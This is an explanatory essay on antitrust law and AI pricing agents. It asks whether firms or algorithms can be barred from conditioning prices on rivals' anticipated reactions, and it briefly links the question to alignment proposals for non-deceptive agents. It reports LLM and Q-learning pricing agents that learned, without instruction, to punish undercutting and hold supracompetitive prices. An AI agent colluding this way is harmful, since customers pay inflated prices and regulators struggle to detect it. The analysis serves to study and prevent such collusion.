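# Can an AI agent be trained or constrained to ignore other agents' anticipated responses?

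## What does it mean to act on how others will respond?

Most actions that involve other people prompt a response, and an agent (a person, firm or computer program) can take that response into account before acting. For example, a petrol station may decide not to cut its price because it expects the station across the road to match any cut. The rival's expected reaction to a cut is an *anticipated response*, and choosing a price partly because of it is *strategic conditioning*.

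Two groups have asked whether anyone can stop an agent from acting on how others will respond. Lawyers and economists in antitrust, the law that protects competition, have argued since the 1960s over whether a court could order firms to set prices without considering how rivals would react. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have proposed agents that disregard how their actions affect other agents' decisions, partly because such an agent would have no reason to deceive anyone.

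Both proposals rest on a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains with a rock and a person. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill needs to know its weight, how firmly it sits and the slope behind it. A person, unlike a rock, has plans and may dodge or hit back, depending on what he expects the kicker to do next. For a long time economists could mostly avoid analysing such responses. In a perfectly competitive market each firm is too small to matter to the others and can treat them as background conditions, and a monopolist has no rivals to think about. LibreTexts' *Games and Strategic Behavior*, a textbook chapter, places strategic behaviour between these extremes, where participants are few enough that each one's choice influences the choices of the rest.

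### Two firms and two prices

Suppose firms A and B sell similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and in each period a firm sells

10 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

units. A firm that raises its price by 1 therefore loses two sales, and one of them goes to the rival. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use the same model with letters in place of the numbers.

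A's profit is its margin times its sales, (A's price − 1) × (10 − 2 × A's price + B's price). If B's price doesn't change, A's profit is highest when A charges 3 plus a quarter of B's price. So when B charges 4, A's best price is also 4, and since the firms are identical, B's best price is 4 when A charges 4. This makes 4 the *competitive price*, the price at which each firm does best given its rival's current price. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that studies of pricing algorithms use this one-round equilibrium as their baseline. The competitive price here is well above the cost of 1. Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) notes that firms in real markets also often have enough market power of their own to charge more than cost without any coordination.

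Both firms could earn more at a higher price. If both charge the same price p, each earns (p − 1) × (10 − p), which is highest at p = 5.50. Any price above 4 is called *supracompetitive*, however it came about. Harrington points out that firms could also get such prices by lobbying the government for a price floor.

| | B charges 5.50 | B charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 5.50 | A earns 20.25, B earns 20.25 | A earns 13.50, B earns 22.50 |
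| A charges 4 | A earns 22.50, B earns 13.50 | A earns 18, B earns 18 |

In a single round A should charge 4 whatever B does. Against a rival at 5.50 it earns 22.50 instead of 20.25, and against a rival at 4 it earns 18 instead of 13.50. B faces the same sums, so both end up at 4 and each goes without the extra 2.25 that the high price would have brought. (With a free choice of price, A's best reply to 5.50 would be 4.375, which earns 22.78. Keeping to two prices makes the arithmetic easier and changes little.)

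### Why the high price can last

Firms usually compete repeatedly, which changes how much they can gain by undercutting each other. Harrington describes a simple pricing rule in which each firm starts at the high price, stays there as long as every firm has done so, and charges the competitive price forever after any undercutting. This is a *reward–punishment scheme* because firms keep their prices high if their rivals do and lower them if a rival undercuts.

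Whether A should hold its price at 5.50 depends on its *discount factor*, the weight it puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. At 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar the period after that is worth 81 cents. If A undercuts, it gains 2.25 once (22.50 instead of 20.25) and then loses 2.25 in every later period (18 instead of 20.25). With a discount factor of d, those later losses are worth 2.25 × d/(1 − d) today. They equal the gain when d is 0.5 and exceed it when d is higher, so holding 5.50 is worthwhile when d is at least 0.5. If A could undercut to 4.375 instead, the threshold would be about 0.53.

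Holding a lower price takes less patience. In this market, if the only alternative is a price of 4, the patience threshold for holding a price p is (p − 4)/3, which is one third for a price of 5 and one sixth for 4.50.

These conditions are easy to meet. If 5% annual interest were the only reason to prefer earlier profits, undercutting would be profitable only if B took at least about fourteen years to react. Real managers have other reasons for impatience, such as the chance that the market changes or that they lose their jobs, but most rivals notice a price cut much sooner than that.

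The threat also has to be credible. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) explains that a threat is credible in this theory when carrying it out is the best choice once the time comes. This threat is credible because 4 is the best reply to 4.

A's reason to hold the high price depends on how it expects B to respond. If A believes that B will charge 5.50 next period no matter what A does, undercutting earns 2.25 more in every period, and no discount factor makes the high price worth holding. Keppo and colleagues extend their model to an intermediate case, in which the rival detects undercutting only some of the time. With the numbers above, their formula gives a threshold discount factor of 1/(1 + the chance of detection). The threshold is 0.5 if the rival always detects undercutting, two thirds if it does so half the time, and 1, which no firm reaches, if it never does.

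The same researchers wrote a discount factor into the instructions of pricing agents built on a large language model. This market had a different demand curve and a competitive price of $1.47. Pairs of agents with a factor of 0.95 settled at about $1.80 on average, while pairs with a factor of 0 settled at $1.47. One of the agents with a factor of 0.95 justified its price as a way of "avoiding a potential price war". The researchers treat such explanations as only suggestive, which seems right, but the prices moved in the direction the theory predicts.

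### Four things a ban could forbid

"Ignore your rivals' responses" sounds like one order. It could mean at least four, which differ in how much they take away. From broadest to narrowest:

| Ban | What it forbids | What firm A may still do |
|---|---|---|
| No-data ban | Using any data about others | Change its price and watch its own sales |
| No-forecast ban | Predicting what others will do | Look up B's price today |
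| Fixed-forecast ban | Letting a forecast of B depend on A's own choice | Predict that B will charge 5.50 next month, and pick the best price against that |
| No-influence ban | Acting in order to change what others do | Predict that B will match a cut to 4, and order stock for 6 sales a period instead of 7.5 |

The stock order shows how the two narrower bans differ. Under a fixed-forecast ban, A must plan as if B's price will stay at 5.50 after the cut, and it ends up with unsold goods. Under a no-influence ban, A may anticipate B's response and prepare for it, but may not hold its own price at 5.50 in order to keep B's price up. A fixed-forecast ban leaves an agent with *forecasting without influence*, which means predicting what others will do while treating their behavior as unaffected by one's own choice.

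A ban on "strategic" behaviour is ambiguous because the word has more than one meaning. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, found that game theorists mostly use it for agents that act on beliefs about what others will do, but that it lacked a sharp definition. They define an agent as strategic if it has some concern for its own payoffs and its behaviour sometimes changes when only the other agents' payoffs change. Suppose B's cost rises from 1 to 2 and nothing changes for A. The competitive price for A then rises from 4 to about 4.13, because B will charge more. A firm that works this out is strategic by their definition even if it never considers influencing B. They also mention a rival usage, in which a strategic agent attends to the effects of its own actions. Strategic conditioning is a narrower form of this second usage,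 limited to effects on other agents.

Ordinary competitors routinely do what the no-data and no-forecast bans would forbid. *How Businesses Set Prices* (2025), a Liberty Street Economics article by economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere, draws on interviews with 33 business decision-makers. A tyre manufacturer said that the biggest consideration was what the competition was doing, and that a 4% rise would not hold if rivals were going up 2%. *Price-setting behaviour* (Morris and de Vincent-Humphreys, 2019) reports on a European Central Bank survey of large firms, which found that firms reviewing their prices pay most attention to costs and competitors' prices. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm may adapt to its rivals' "existing or anticipated conduct" and may use algorithms to monitor their prices. Forbidding this in the name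 of competition would be odd, since A's best price depends on B's.

A firm can obey the fixed-forecast ban and still compete. If two firms start at 5.50 and each takes the other's last price as given, both prices fall to 4.375, then to about 4.09, then 4.02, and continue down towards 4. The tyre manufacturer's reasoning fits this pattern, since it takes its rivals' 2% as given. Not every ordinary firm reasons this way. One reason Morris and de Vincent-Humphreys give for slow price changes is the fear that competitors will not follow. A firm with that fear has considered how its rivals would respond, which the ban forbids. But if it concludes that nobody will follow, it sets the same price as a firm that simply took its rivals' prices as given.

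One well-known alleged violation of the no-influence ban involves Project Nessie, an Amazon algorithm. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims that Amazon used it to find products on which other shopping sites would follow a price rise. According to the complaint, as Fortune (2023) reported, Amazon raised those prices, kept them up when the others followed, and made more than $1 billion in excess profit. Amazon replied that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" an old algorithm. No court has decided the matter, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, from October 2026, describes the two sides as still disputing whether the trial should begin in late March 2027.

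### Regret

Computer scientists who study learning algorithms use a measure called *regret*, which relies on the fixed-forecast assumption. Regret is how much more an agent could have earned by following a different rule if the others had still acted as they did.

In a ten-period example with no discounting, B follows Harrington's rule, charging 5.50 until A undercuts and 4 from the next period on.

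| A's price in all ten periods | A earned | With the other price, had B's actual prices stayed the same | With the other price, had B reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | 202.50 | 225.00 | 184.50 |
| 4 | 184.50 | 141.75 | 202.50 |

If A holds 5.50 throughout, its regret is 22.50, because charging 4 against B's actual prices would have earned 225. But 5.50 was still the better choice, since B would have reacted to a price of 4 and A would have earned 18 less. In the bottom row, A has no regret but earns 18 less than it would have by holding 5.50.

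Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, objected on these grounds to the standard measure, ordinary regret. It compares an agent's earnings with those in a "peculiar situation" where the opponent reacts to the moves the agent made while the agent secretly plays different ones. They proposed *policy regret*, which counts how the opponent would have reacted to the different moves. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proved that against some opponents, doing well by either measure means doing badly by the other, and the table has a small example. More recent work, such as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), also calls ordinary regret inadequate against opponents who adapt. That defect is useful to someone who wants to forbid strategic conditioning, because a firm with low ordinary regret is pricing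 well against its rivals' moves as if its own prices had no effect on them.

Arora and colleagues also showed that a small change can turn one kind of learner into the other. Their method makes an ordinary learning algorithm hold each action for a block of rounds, longer than the opponent's memory, and scores the action by its average result over the block. Suppose B copies whatever A charged in the previous period. An algorithm that chooses afresh each period and keeps its ordinary regret low must end up charging 4 nearly always, because 4 earns at least 2.25 more in any given period. If the same algorithm uses ten-period blocks, B's reaction falls inside the block. A block at 5.50 then averages at least 19.58, while a block at 4 averages at most 18.45, so the algorithm learns to charge 5.50. Its only input is its own profits, so it fully complies with the no-data and no-forecast bans, but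 its high price still depends entirely on B's responses.

### Three tests

Any proposed ban has to pass three tests before it is of much use.

It is hard to specify a ban on acting on anticipated responses so that it is clear, for any agent and any action, whether the agent complied. Harrington's pricing rule, "Charge 5.50 until somebody undercuts, then 4", illustrates the difficulty. The rule refers only to past prices, but one firm might adopt it because it expects the threat to deter its rival from undercutting, while another might copy it from a manual. Wright and Leyton-Brown raise the general problem that a rule written without mentioning beliefs about others may have an equivalent version that depends on them. LCDT, a proposed decision theory whose agent reasons as if its action could not affect any agent's decision, is one attempt to specify a fixed-forecast ban precisely.

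One idea for training or building an agent to ignore others' anticipated responses is to shorten its horizon. A myopic agent counts only near consequences, so it has little reason to respond to a threat about next year. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It adds a penalty to a pricing agent's learning rule and proves that learning then cannot stably settle on high prices held up by threats. The method, called CURB, has to observe competitors' actions, so it would violate a ban on using that data.

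An outsider who sees only prices may not be able to verify that an agent is ignoring other agents' anticipated responses. Keppo and colleagues measured prices and did not claim to identify the reasoning that produced them, and they note that nobody can check the reasoning of human executives either. In the two-firm market, the competitive price is (10 + 2 × cost)/3, which is 4 at the market's unit cost of 1 and would be 5.50 at a unit cost of 3.25. An outsider who sees both firms charging 5.50 and does not know their costs therefore cannot tell whether they fear retaliation or have not considered it.

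## Why did courts decide they could not order firms to ignore their rivals?

Firms A and B in the two-firm market could reach a price of 5.50 in two ways. Their managers could meet and agree on it, which would break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute against agreements in restraint of trade. Or, without the managers ever speaking, each firm could keep its price at 5.50 because it expects the other to match any cut, and customers would pay the same. This is *interdependent pricing*, which economists call tacit collusion and lawyers call conscious parallelism.

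For a time in the mid-twentieth century, American lawyers were unsure whether interdependent pricing was also illegal. Panner (2018), in *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep*, credits the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in Theatre Enterprises and a 1962 article by Donald Turner with settling the matter. The Court held that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove a conspiracy. Turner, the leading antitrust authority of the day, argued that courts had no workable remedy for such pricing.

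### Turner's argument

Turner started from the fact that sellers in a small market inevitably affect one another. *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"* (Farrell, 2023) puts numbers on his example. Every seller begins with 990 sales. One then cuts its price enough to double its sales, taking the extra 990 equally from the others. Each of the others responds by cutting its price enough to win back what it lost, taking those sales equally from all the other sellers.

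| Sellers in the market | Sales each rival loses at first | What the price cutter gains after rivals react |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 980 |
| 3 | 495 | 495 |
| 2 | 990 | 0 |

Farrell works through the first two cases, and the third follows from the same arithmetic. A seller that ignores its rivals' reactions will be wrong by about 1% if it is one of a hundred sellers, but will expect twice the gain it actually gets if it is one of three.

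Turner reasoned that the seller among a hundred and the seller among three both choose the most profitable price given the facts of their market. In the small market, those facts include the rivals' reactions. Turner thought it would be odd to condemn the second seller for considering them, since he regarded setting the best price in light of all market facts as "vitally necessary to make competitive markets function".

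Panner reports that Turner thought interdependent pricing might well count as concerted action under Section 1, but saw a problem with what a court could order the firms to do. If it told them to stop considering their rivals' probable reactions, it would be demanding irrational behaviour. If it instead told them to charge less, it would have to say how much less, and would end up regulating their prices as a commission regulates an electricity company's.

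In the two-firm market, a court could forbid A to consider B's reactions by ordering it to charge 3 plus a quarter of B's current price, which is A's best price if B's price doesn't change. That order is clear, and A could follow it. But to write it, the court would have to know A's costs and its customers' demand, and it would have to rewrite the order whenever either changed. If A's unit cost rose by 1, for example, the formula should give a price 0.50 higher. An order that only restricted A's reasoning would avoid this work, but nobody could tell from A's price whether A had obeyed.

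How irrational the order would be depends on the kind of reaction A has to ignore. Farrell points out that the rivals in Turner's example cut their prices because they are losing customers to a price that is still in force. They would do so whether or not anyone foresaw it, so a firm that ignores their reaction will misjudge its own sales. The punishment in Harrington's pricing rule, under which firms charge 4 forever after any undercutting, responds to undercutting that is already over, and deters it only if firms expect the punishment. Farrell notes that each firm could rationally overlook past undercutting if the others did. An order to disregard threats of that kind would require much less of a firm than an order to disregard the ordinary reactions in Turner's example, although a court that sees one firm follow another's price cut may struggle to tell which kind of reaction it is.

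### Breyer's question

Judges adopted Turner's view. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* (Lopatka, 1996) counted 65 court opinions that cited Turner's article, and said the Supreme Court had cited it six times. Plaintiffs who could show only parallel prices had to look for "plus factors", additional facts suggesting that the firms had agreed.

The case most relevant to an order about reasoning is *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (Breyer, 1988). Clamp-All, a maker of pipe couplings, sued a trade association of pipe manufacturers and several of its members, partly because the members published identical price lists. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, explained in the opinion that each firm had its own reason to copy the industry leader's prices. If a firm charged more, it could lose customers, and if it charged less, the others might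 match it.

Breyer called such pricing undesirable but said courts allowed it because they could hardly devise a remedy that a judge could enforce. He asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors", and cited a treatise that Turner had co-written. The question mattered little in this case because Clamp-All would have benefited from high prices charged by its rivals.

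The same opinion describes a kind of interdependent behaviour that the authorities did forbid. Under *basing-point pricing*, every firm charges for delivery as if it shipped from one fixed place, say Chicago, wherever its factory is. Each firm then knows what its rivals are supposed to charge any customer, and can spot a secret discount more easily. Breyer noted that agencies had banned the practice even where firms had come to use it without any agreement, because the agencies believed they had a suitable remedy in ordering firms to stop calculating freight that way.

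A ban of this kind can work without limiting how firms reason about each other. It makes undercutting harder to detect, so firms need more patience to keep prices high, and moderately impatient ones will now undercut.

Agencies can take this only so far. In the 1980s the FTC challenged several practices in the market for petrol additives, including delivered pricing and clauses promising customers the best available price. *Posner's Program for the Antitrust Division* (Lopatka and Page, 1995) recounts that an appeals court rejected the case in 1984, partly because each practice had benefits of its own.

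### Posner's reply, and his change of mind

Richard Posner, then a law professor, answered Turner in 1969. He drew on work by the economist George Stigler, who had argued that having few sellers does not automatically lead to high prices. One seller has to raise its price, the others have to follow, and all of them have to resist undercutting each other. Posner saw this as a form of cooperation, so he thought Section 1 could cover it.

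Panner gives an example of such cooperation. Five firms sell identical goods and have capacity to spare. One raises its price, and will have to back down unless the other four follow. If they do follow, although nothing in the market forces them to, their price rises amount to accepting an offer, and the firms have reached something like an agreement through their prices.

Lopatka and Page explain that if high prices come automatically from firms recognising their self-interest, penalties and injunctions are useless and the government would have to break up the firms. If high prices take some coordination, the government can deter it or prohibit the practices that make it possible. Posner described a deliberate restriction of output by competitors as "conduct that rational men can avoid", and thought the threat of high enough damages would deter it.

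Posner also proposed a way to find offenders without evidence of meetings. Investigators would first identify markets with few sellers, many small buyers and a standard product, where coordination should be easy. They would then look for signs of coordination, such as stable relative market shares among the leading firms. He admitted to "considerable doubt" that either step was fully practicable.

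The US Justice Department tried something close to this in investigations in the late 1970s. According to Lopatka and Page, none of them led to a case. Page, then a trial attorney at the department, had recommended one of them, into electricity meters. The lack of cases is fairly strong evidence that the offence is hard to prove, but we can learn little from it about whether firms would have complied, because no court penalised them.

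By 2015 Posner was a judge and had come to agree with Turner's conclusion. Customers had sued four mobile carriers that had each raised the price of a single text message from as little as 2 cents to 20 cents over about three years, while their costs fell. One T-Mobile executive had called an increase "colusive" in an email. Writing for the court in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, Posner (2015) held that the carriers' conduct fitted tacit collusion, which is legal, and that tacit collusion probably should be legal.

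Posner's main reason was close to Breyer's question. If tacit collusion were illegal, a seller in a market prone to it would not know what to charge, and might have to prove that its price only just covered its costs. A new firm that charged the going price would also be at legal risk, so the law might discourage entry. Posner's best example is "sleepers", customers who stay with their supplier out of habit. Each firm may leave its rivals' sleepers alone because it fears retaliation. He asked whether a court would have to order firms to raid one another's customers, and how vigorously.

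Panner, who represented Verizon in the case, thinks the carriers had not colluded even tacitly. He asks whether a firm's price rise would have been profitable if its rivals had kept their prices unchanged. For a seller of a standard commodity it usually would not, because the customers would leave. But few people chose a carrier by the price of a single text message. T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint for most of the period and noticed little benefit. Although Panner was not a neutral observer, his test is useful because it holds the rivals' behaviour fixed, as a fixed-forecast ban requires. It also suggests that a court that looked only at parallel price rises could easily punish the wrong firms.

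The dispute has continued. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) argued in a court brief that interdependence does not explain supracompetitive prices, much the same objection Posner raised in 1969.

### Kaplow's answer: penalise the price

The fullest reply to Turner comes from Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor. In *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing* (Kaplow, 2011), he proposes that the law penalise firms for successfully coordinating on high prices, however they did it, which he calls the direct approach.

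Kaplow found the worry that courts would be ordering firms to act irrationally throughout the antitrust literature. In 1968, for example, a White House task force wrote that antitrust law could not order firms "to ignore each other's existence". He thinks this overlooks the obvious point that penalties change what is rational. A hungry shopper might find it rational to steal an apple if theft were legal, but not if the penalty were high enough. In the same way, a firm that expects a heavy penalty for following a rival's price rise will find it more profitable not to follow, and its managers can go on thinking about their rivals as usual.

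The two-firm market shows how such a penalty might work. Each firm earns an extra 2.25 a period by keeping its price at 5.50 instead of 4. Its customers pay 1.50 too much on each of 4.5 units, or 6.75 in all. American private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, which would be 20.25. Leaving aside delays and legal costs, the high price stops being worthwhile once the firm has more than a one in nine chance of having to pay.

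Kaplow also thinks Turner and his followers were wrong to focus on injunctions. An injunction only requires firms to stop, so a firm with nothing else to fear would keep its price high until somebody caught it. And a firm obeys an injunction only because it expects a penalty for disobeying, so the law might as well penalize the high price from the start. If the penalties deter firms, courts don't need to write the order that Breyer could not word.

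Another common objection is that a monopolist may lawfully charge a high price, so it would be inconsistent to punish several firms for doing the same. Kaplow replies that this reasoning would make ordinary cartels legal too. The law is deliberately stricter with groups of competitors than with single firms.

Kaplow does take seriously the difficulty of telling coordinated prices from competitive ones. Suppose A and B have unit costs of 3.25, so that 5.50 is the competitive price and each earns about 10.13 a period. A court that mistakenly put their costs at 1 would penalize each firm 20.25 for every period, twice what it had earned. To be safe from such a mistake, the firms would have to charge 4 and earn 4.50 each. Penalties big enough to deter coordination can therefore do a lot of damage to innocent firms.

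Kaplow would reduce this risk by using all available evidence, including sudden price wars, internal documents and any record of contact between the firms. He would also demand stronger proof where mistakes would do serious harm, and set lower penalties where the apparent overcharge is small. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much coordination such a system would catch or how often it would make mistakes. Turner's worry about price regulation still partly applies, because Kaplow's court wouldn't have to set future prices but would have to estimate what the competitive price would have been.

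### The paradox of proof

Most courts and commentators prefer to prohibit certain kinds of communication, such as secret meetings about future prices. That seems more manageable, since firms can easily obey a rule against meeting. But firms that do meet will hide it, so courts often have to infer the meeting from circumstantial evidence, including how easily firms could coordinate in that market.

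Kaplow worked out where this inference leads:

- **Coordination is nearly impossible.** The firms probably did not meet, because a meeting would have achieved nothing. They are not liable.
- **Coordination is possible but difficult.** If prices are nevertheless high, the firms probably needed to talk. They are liable.
- **Coordination is very easy.** The firms could have raised prices just by watching each other, so high prices are weak evidence of a meeting. They are not liable.

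The third group contains the markets where customers have most to fear. Evidence that a market is especially dangerous ends up protecting the firms in it, which Kaplow calls the *paradox of proof*. A defendant could sensibly argue that coordination in its industry is very hard or very easy, but not that it is somewhere in between. Posner's 2015 opinion has a mild version of the problem. He observed that having few firms makes it easier both to fix prices secretly and to follow a leader without any secret agreement.

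How much this matters depends on how often firms can keep prices high without talking. Many of the commentators Kaplow cites think they rarely can. If so, the third group is small, and high prices in a concentrated market are usually good evidence that the firms talked. But then banning communication would catch nearly the same firms as banning all coordinated pricing, and Kaplow wonders why the commentators insist so strongly on the difference. If silent coordination is common, a ban on communication would miss many of the worst cases.

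He also doubts one of the paradox's assumptions. Talking might be worth more in an easy market, for example if it raised the markup from 30% to 50% there but only from 10% to 15% in a harder one. Prosecutors have caught many groups of firms that met secretly in markets with few sellers and standard products. The size of the third group is therefore an empirical question, and Kaplow had only limited evidence on it.

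A ban on communication also needs a definition of communication. Kaplow imagines two petrol stations on adjacent corners in a remote place. In one version, the owners settle on a high price in a secret conversation. In the other, they exchange the same offers and replies by changing the prices on their signs. Most lawyers would find an agreement only in the first version, although both end with the same understanding and the same price. If the law bans only listed kinds of communication, firms will find others, but if it bans everything that works equally well, it also bans interdependent pricing. *Communication and Concerted Action*, a law review article on how to define the offence, accepts that courts would still have to infer agreements from ambiguous evidence under a clearer definition, but argues that they would at least know what they were trying to infer.

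### The European rule

European law reaches a similar result through different reasoning. In Suiker Unie (1975), a case about sugar producers, the European Court of Justice held that each firm must decide independently what to do on the market, but keeps the right to adapt intelligently to what its competitors are doing or are expected to do. Firms may not make contact, directly or indirectly, to influence a competitor's conduct or to reveal their own plans to it. The European Commission restated the right to adapt in its 2023 guidelines.

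The Court's requirement that firms act "independently" still allows them to use data about rivals and forecast what those rivals will do. It restricts attempts to influence rivals only when they are made through contact. For example, firm A may not telephone firm B to say that it will match any price cut, but it may hold its price at 5.50 because it expects B to match a cut. B may then draw its own conclusions from A's price.

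### Three different remedies

Suppose A and B both charge 5.50, have unit costs of 1 and have never been in contact. The remedies in this dispute would have very different effects on them.

| Remedy | What A and B would have to do | What a court would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| An order about reasoning | Stop counting each other's reactions when they set prices | How each firm chose its price |
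| A penalty on outcomes | Charge less, or pay | What the competitive price is |
| A ban on communication | Nothing | Whether they had been in contact |

Breyer's question applies only to the first remedy. In his reply, Kaplow makes a good case for the second but does not show that a court could enforce the first. Harrington returns to the first in his proposal for pricing algorithms, arguing that a court can examine a program in ways it cannot examine a manager's mind.

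The first two remedies also need different kinds of agent. A penalty changes a firm's price only if the firm expects a court to respond to that price. An agent that ignored everyone's anticipated responses, including the court's, would not be deterred.

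## Does the order become enforceable when an algorithm sets the price?

Many firms now leave pricing to software, whose pricing rule is in code or stored numbers that others could in principle examine. Harrington concluded that the law could ban some of these rules outright, although courts had given up on banning the same reasoning in people.

Harrington also saw a new need for a ban. Suppose two competing online booksellers each buy a program that tries out pricing rules and keeps whichever earns most. Neither manager knows about the other's purchase or understands how the program works. After some months, both prices rise and stay high because the programs have settled on a reward–punishment scheme. Section 1 requires an agreement, but the managers have not communicated and did not foresee the result. A plaintiff could argue that the programs themselves agreed. Harrington doubts that a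 court would accept this, partly because of the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program can handle symbols correctly without understanding them. He therefore thinks both firms would be acting lawfully.

### How pricing programs learned to punish

The programs in the best-known experiments use *Q-learning*, a simple form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation and a price. The number estimates how much profit will follow, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest number but occasionally tries another. After each period it adjusts the number for the price it has just charged, moving it part of the way towards

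this period's profit + discount factor × the highest number in the next situation.

Harrington's example has two firms and two prices. Each firm earns 2 if both charge the low price and 4 if both charge the high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the rival charges the high price until somebody undercuts, then charges the low price forever. When both firms have just charged the high price, the program's number for charging it again settles at 40, the discounted value of earning 4 in every period. Its number for undercutting settles at 24 (6 now plus 0.9 × 20 for earning 2 in every later period), so the program keeps its price high.

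The table contains no description of the rival or forecast of its behavior. The rival's punishment affects the program only by lowering the number for undercutting, which would be 60 instead of 24 if the rival kept its price high regardless. The program's price still depends on the rival's response, because past responses have shaped that number.

In 2018 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested whether two such programs would arrive at such a scheme without being instructed to. In the version Harrington reports, each program chose between two prices and stored only the prices from the previous period, so its table had eight numbers, one for each price in each of four situations. At the start, the low price had the higher number in every situation. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million periods each.

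The programs ended up competing, charging a low price in every situation, 18.3% of the time. More than half the time they used some kind of collusive rule and charged the high price. Under the rule Harrington singles out, which accounted for 43%, the programs respond to any undercutting with one period of low prices and then go back to high ones. They took 165,000 periods on average to learn to collude, or about 115 days if they changed prices every minute.

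Harrington's illustrative profits don't quite fit this result. Undercutting raises profit by 2 at once and lowers it by 2 a period later, so a program that discounts the future at all would do slightly better by undercutting. A somewhat smaller gain from undercutting, or a longer punishment, would remove the problem.

A second study by the same economists, published in 2020, gives better evidence of why the prices stayed high. Sethi reports in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, a 2026 law review article, that prices ended above the competitive level in nearly all of the study's simulations. With three or four programs, profits also stayed well above the competitive level, though the coordination was less durable. To check whether the programs had simply failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period.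 The other responded by lowering its own prices for a while, which made the cut unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a cut in this way.

These were simple, unchanging markets, and Harrington wrote that he was sceptical of anyone who claimed to know whether programs could learn to collude in real ones. Sethi cites some later evidence from real markets, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. It looked at places where only two stations stood within a kilometre of each other. Margins did not change when only one of the two adopted a particular pricing program, but they rose by 29% when both did. We would expect this if the programs had learned to coordinate, although we can't tell from margins alone what rules they were following.

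### Harrington's ban

Harrington proposes that the law prohibit certain pricing algorithms, whether or not the firms have agreed on anything. A firm could charge any price it liked, but could not use a program that runs a reward–punishment scheme. A court would test for such a scheme by reading the program's code, or by giving the program data and observing the prices it sets.

He describes the aim as stopping a program from conditioning its actions on how rivals' programs will respond, when those responses support supracompetitive prices. The program may not raise its price on the condition that rivals will match the rise, or hold a price because a cut would start a price war. This is close to a no-influence ban, since the program may still forecast what rivals will charge.

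In the example with two prices, Harrington would ban any rule that depends on the rival's past prices. He explicitly does not propose this for real markets, where a firm often needs its rivals' latest prices to work out its own best price.

The proposal therefore depends on whether the properties that make a program collusive are separate from the ones that make it useful. Harrington lists four things a pricing program does well:

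- It estimates how demand depends on price.
- It finds the best price for current conditions.
- It adjusts quickly when conditions change.
- It tailors prices to individual customers.

None of these abilities requires influencing a rival. A program may use rivals' past prices to estimate demand, and a more sophisticated one may forecast their future prices, but neither has to try to change those prices. Some of these abilities should make collusion harder. A program that experiments with prices to learn about demand will disturb any stable high price, and rivals cannot easily monitor prices that differ from customer to customer.

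This seems most plausible for programs built in two parts, one that estimates demand and one that picks the best price given that estimate. An inspector could check whether the first part also estimates rivals' reactions. In a Q-learning table, each number combines what customers will do with what the rival will do. To remove the rival's part from the 24 in the earlier example, someone would have to work out what the number would have been if the rival had not reacted.

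Speed is another difficulty, because a program that adjusts to a change in demand within minutes can punish a price cut just as quickly. Harrington is right that fast adjustment has an innocent purpose, but it also makes threats more effective. Sethi accepts Harrington's claim that the useful and collusive properties are separate, but also writes that the informational advantages that make these programs efficient make them "potent instruments of tacit collusion".

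### Choosing what to ban

Harrington suggests judging any proposed ban by its *likelihood ratio*:

chance that the ban covers a collusive program ÷ chance that it covers a competitive program.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pricing programs in use are collusive.

| | Collusive programs caught | Competitive programs caught | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | 80 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 20 |
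| Broad ban | 95 of 100 | 171 of 900 | 5 |

The broad ban catches 15 more offenders and 135 more innocent firms. Harrington thinks a ban should have a reasonably high ratio, but not necessarily the highest, because a ban that caught one collusive program in a hundred and no competitive ones would have an infinite ratio and achieve almost nothing. He also concedes that if every property that helps a program collude also makes it more efficient, no ban will have a high ratio and the approach fails.

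To find out, he proposes a research programme in three steps. Researchers would first run many kinds of learning programs in simulated markets and record whether prices ended up competitive. They would then inspect or test the resulting pricing rules for properties that appear with high prices but not with competitive ones. Finally, they would rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden, to see whether high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay undistorted. The last step matters because a learning program that cannot use one collusive rule may find another that was not forbidden.

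Harrington compares the task to preventing discrimination by programs that assess loans or insurance. A lender can withhold an applicant's race from such a program, but the program may infer it from the applicant's address, income and education. A pricing program can infer a rival's price just as easily. In the market where firms A and B choose between 5.50 and 4, A sells 4.5 units at 5.50 when B also charges 5.50, and 3 units when B charges 4. A's program can therefore infer B's price from A's own price and sales alone, and punish B for charging 4. Harrington expects collusion to be harder to prevent than discrimination because it involves several programs that affect one another.

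He doubts that Section 1 could support his ban and instead suggests Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition".

### Have algorithms solved the problems of proof and remedy?

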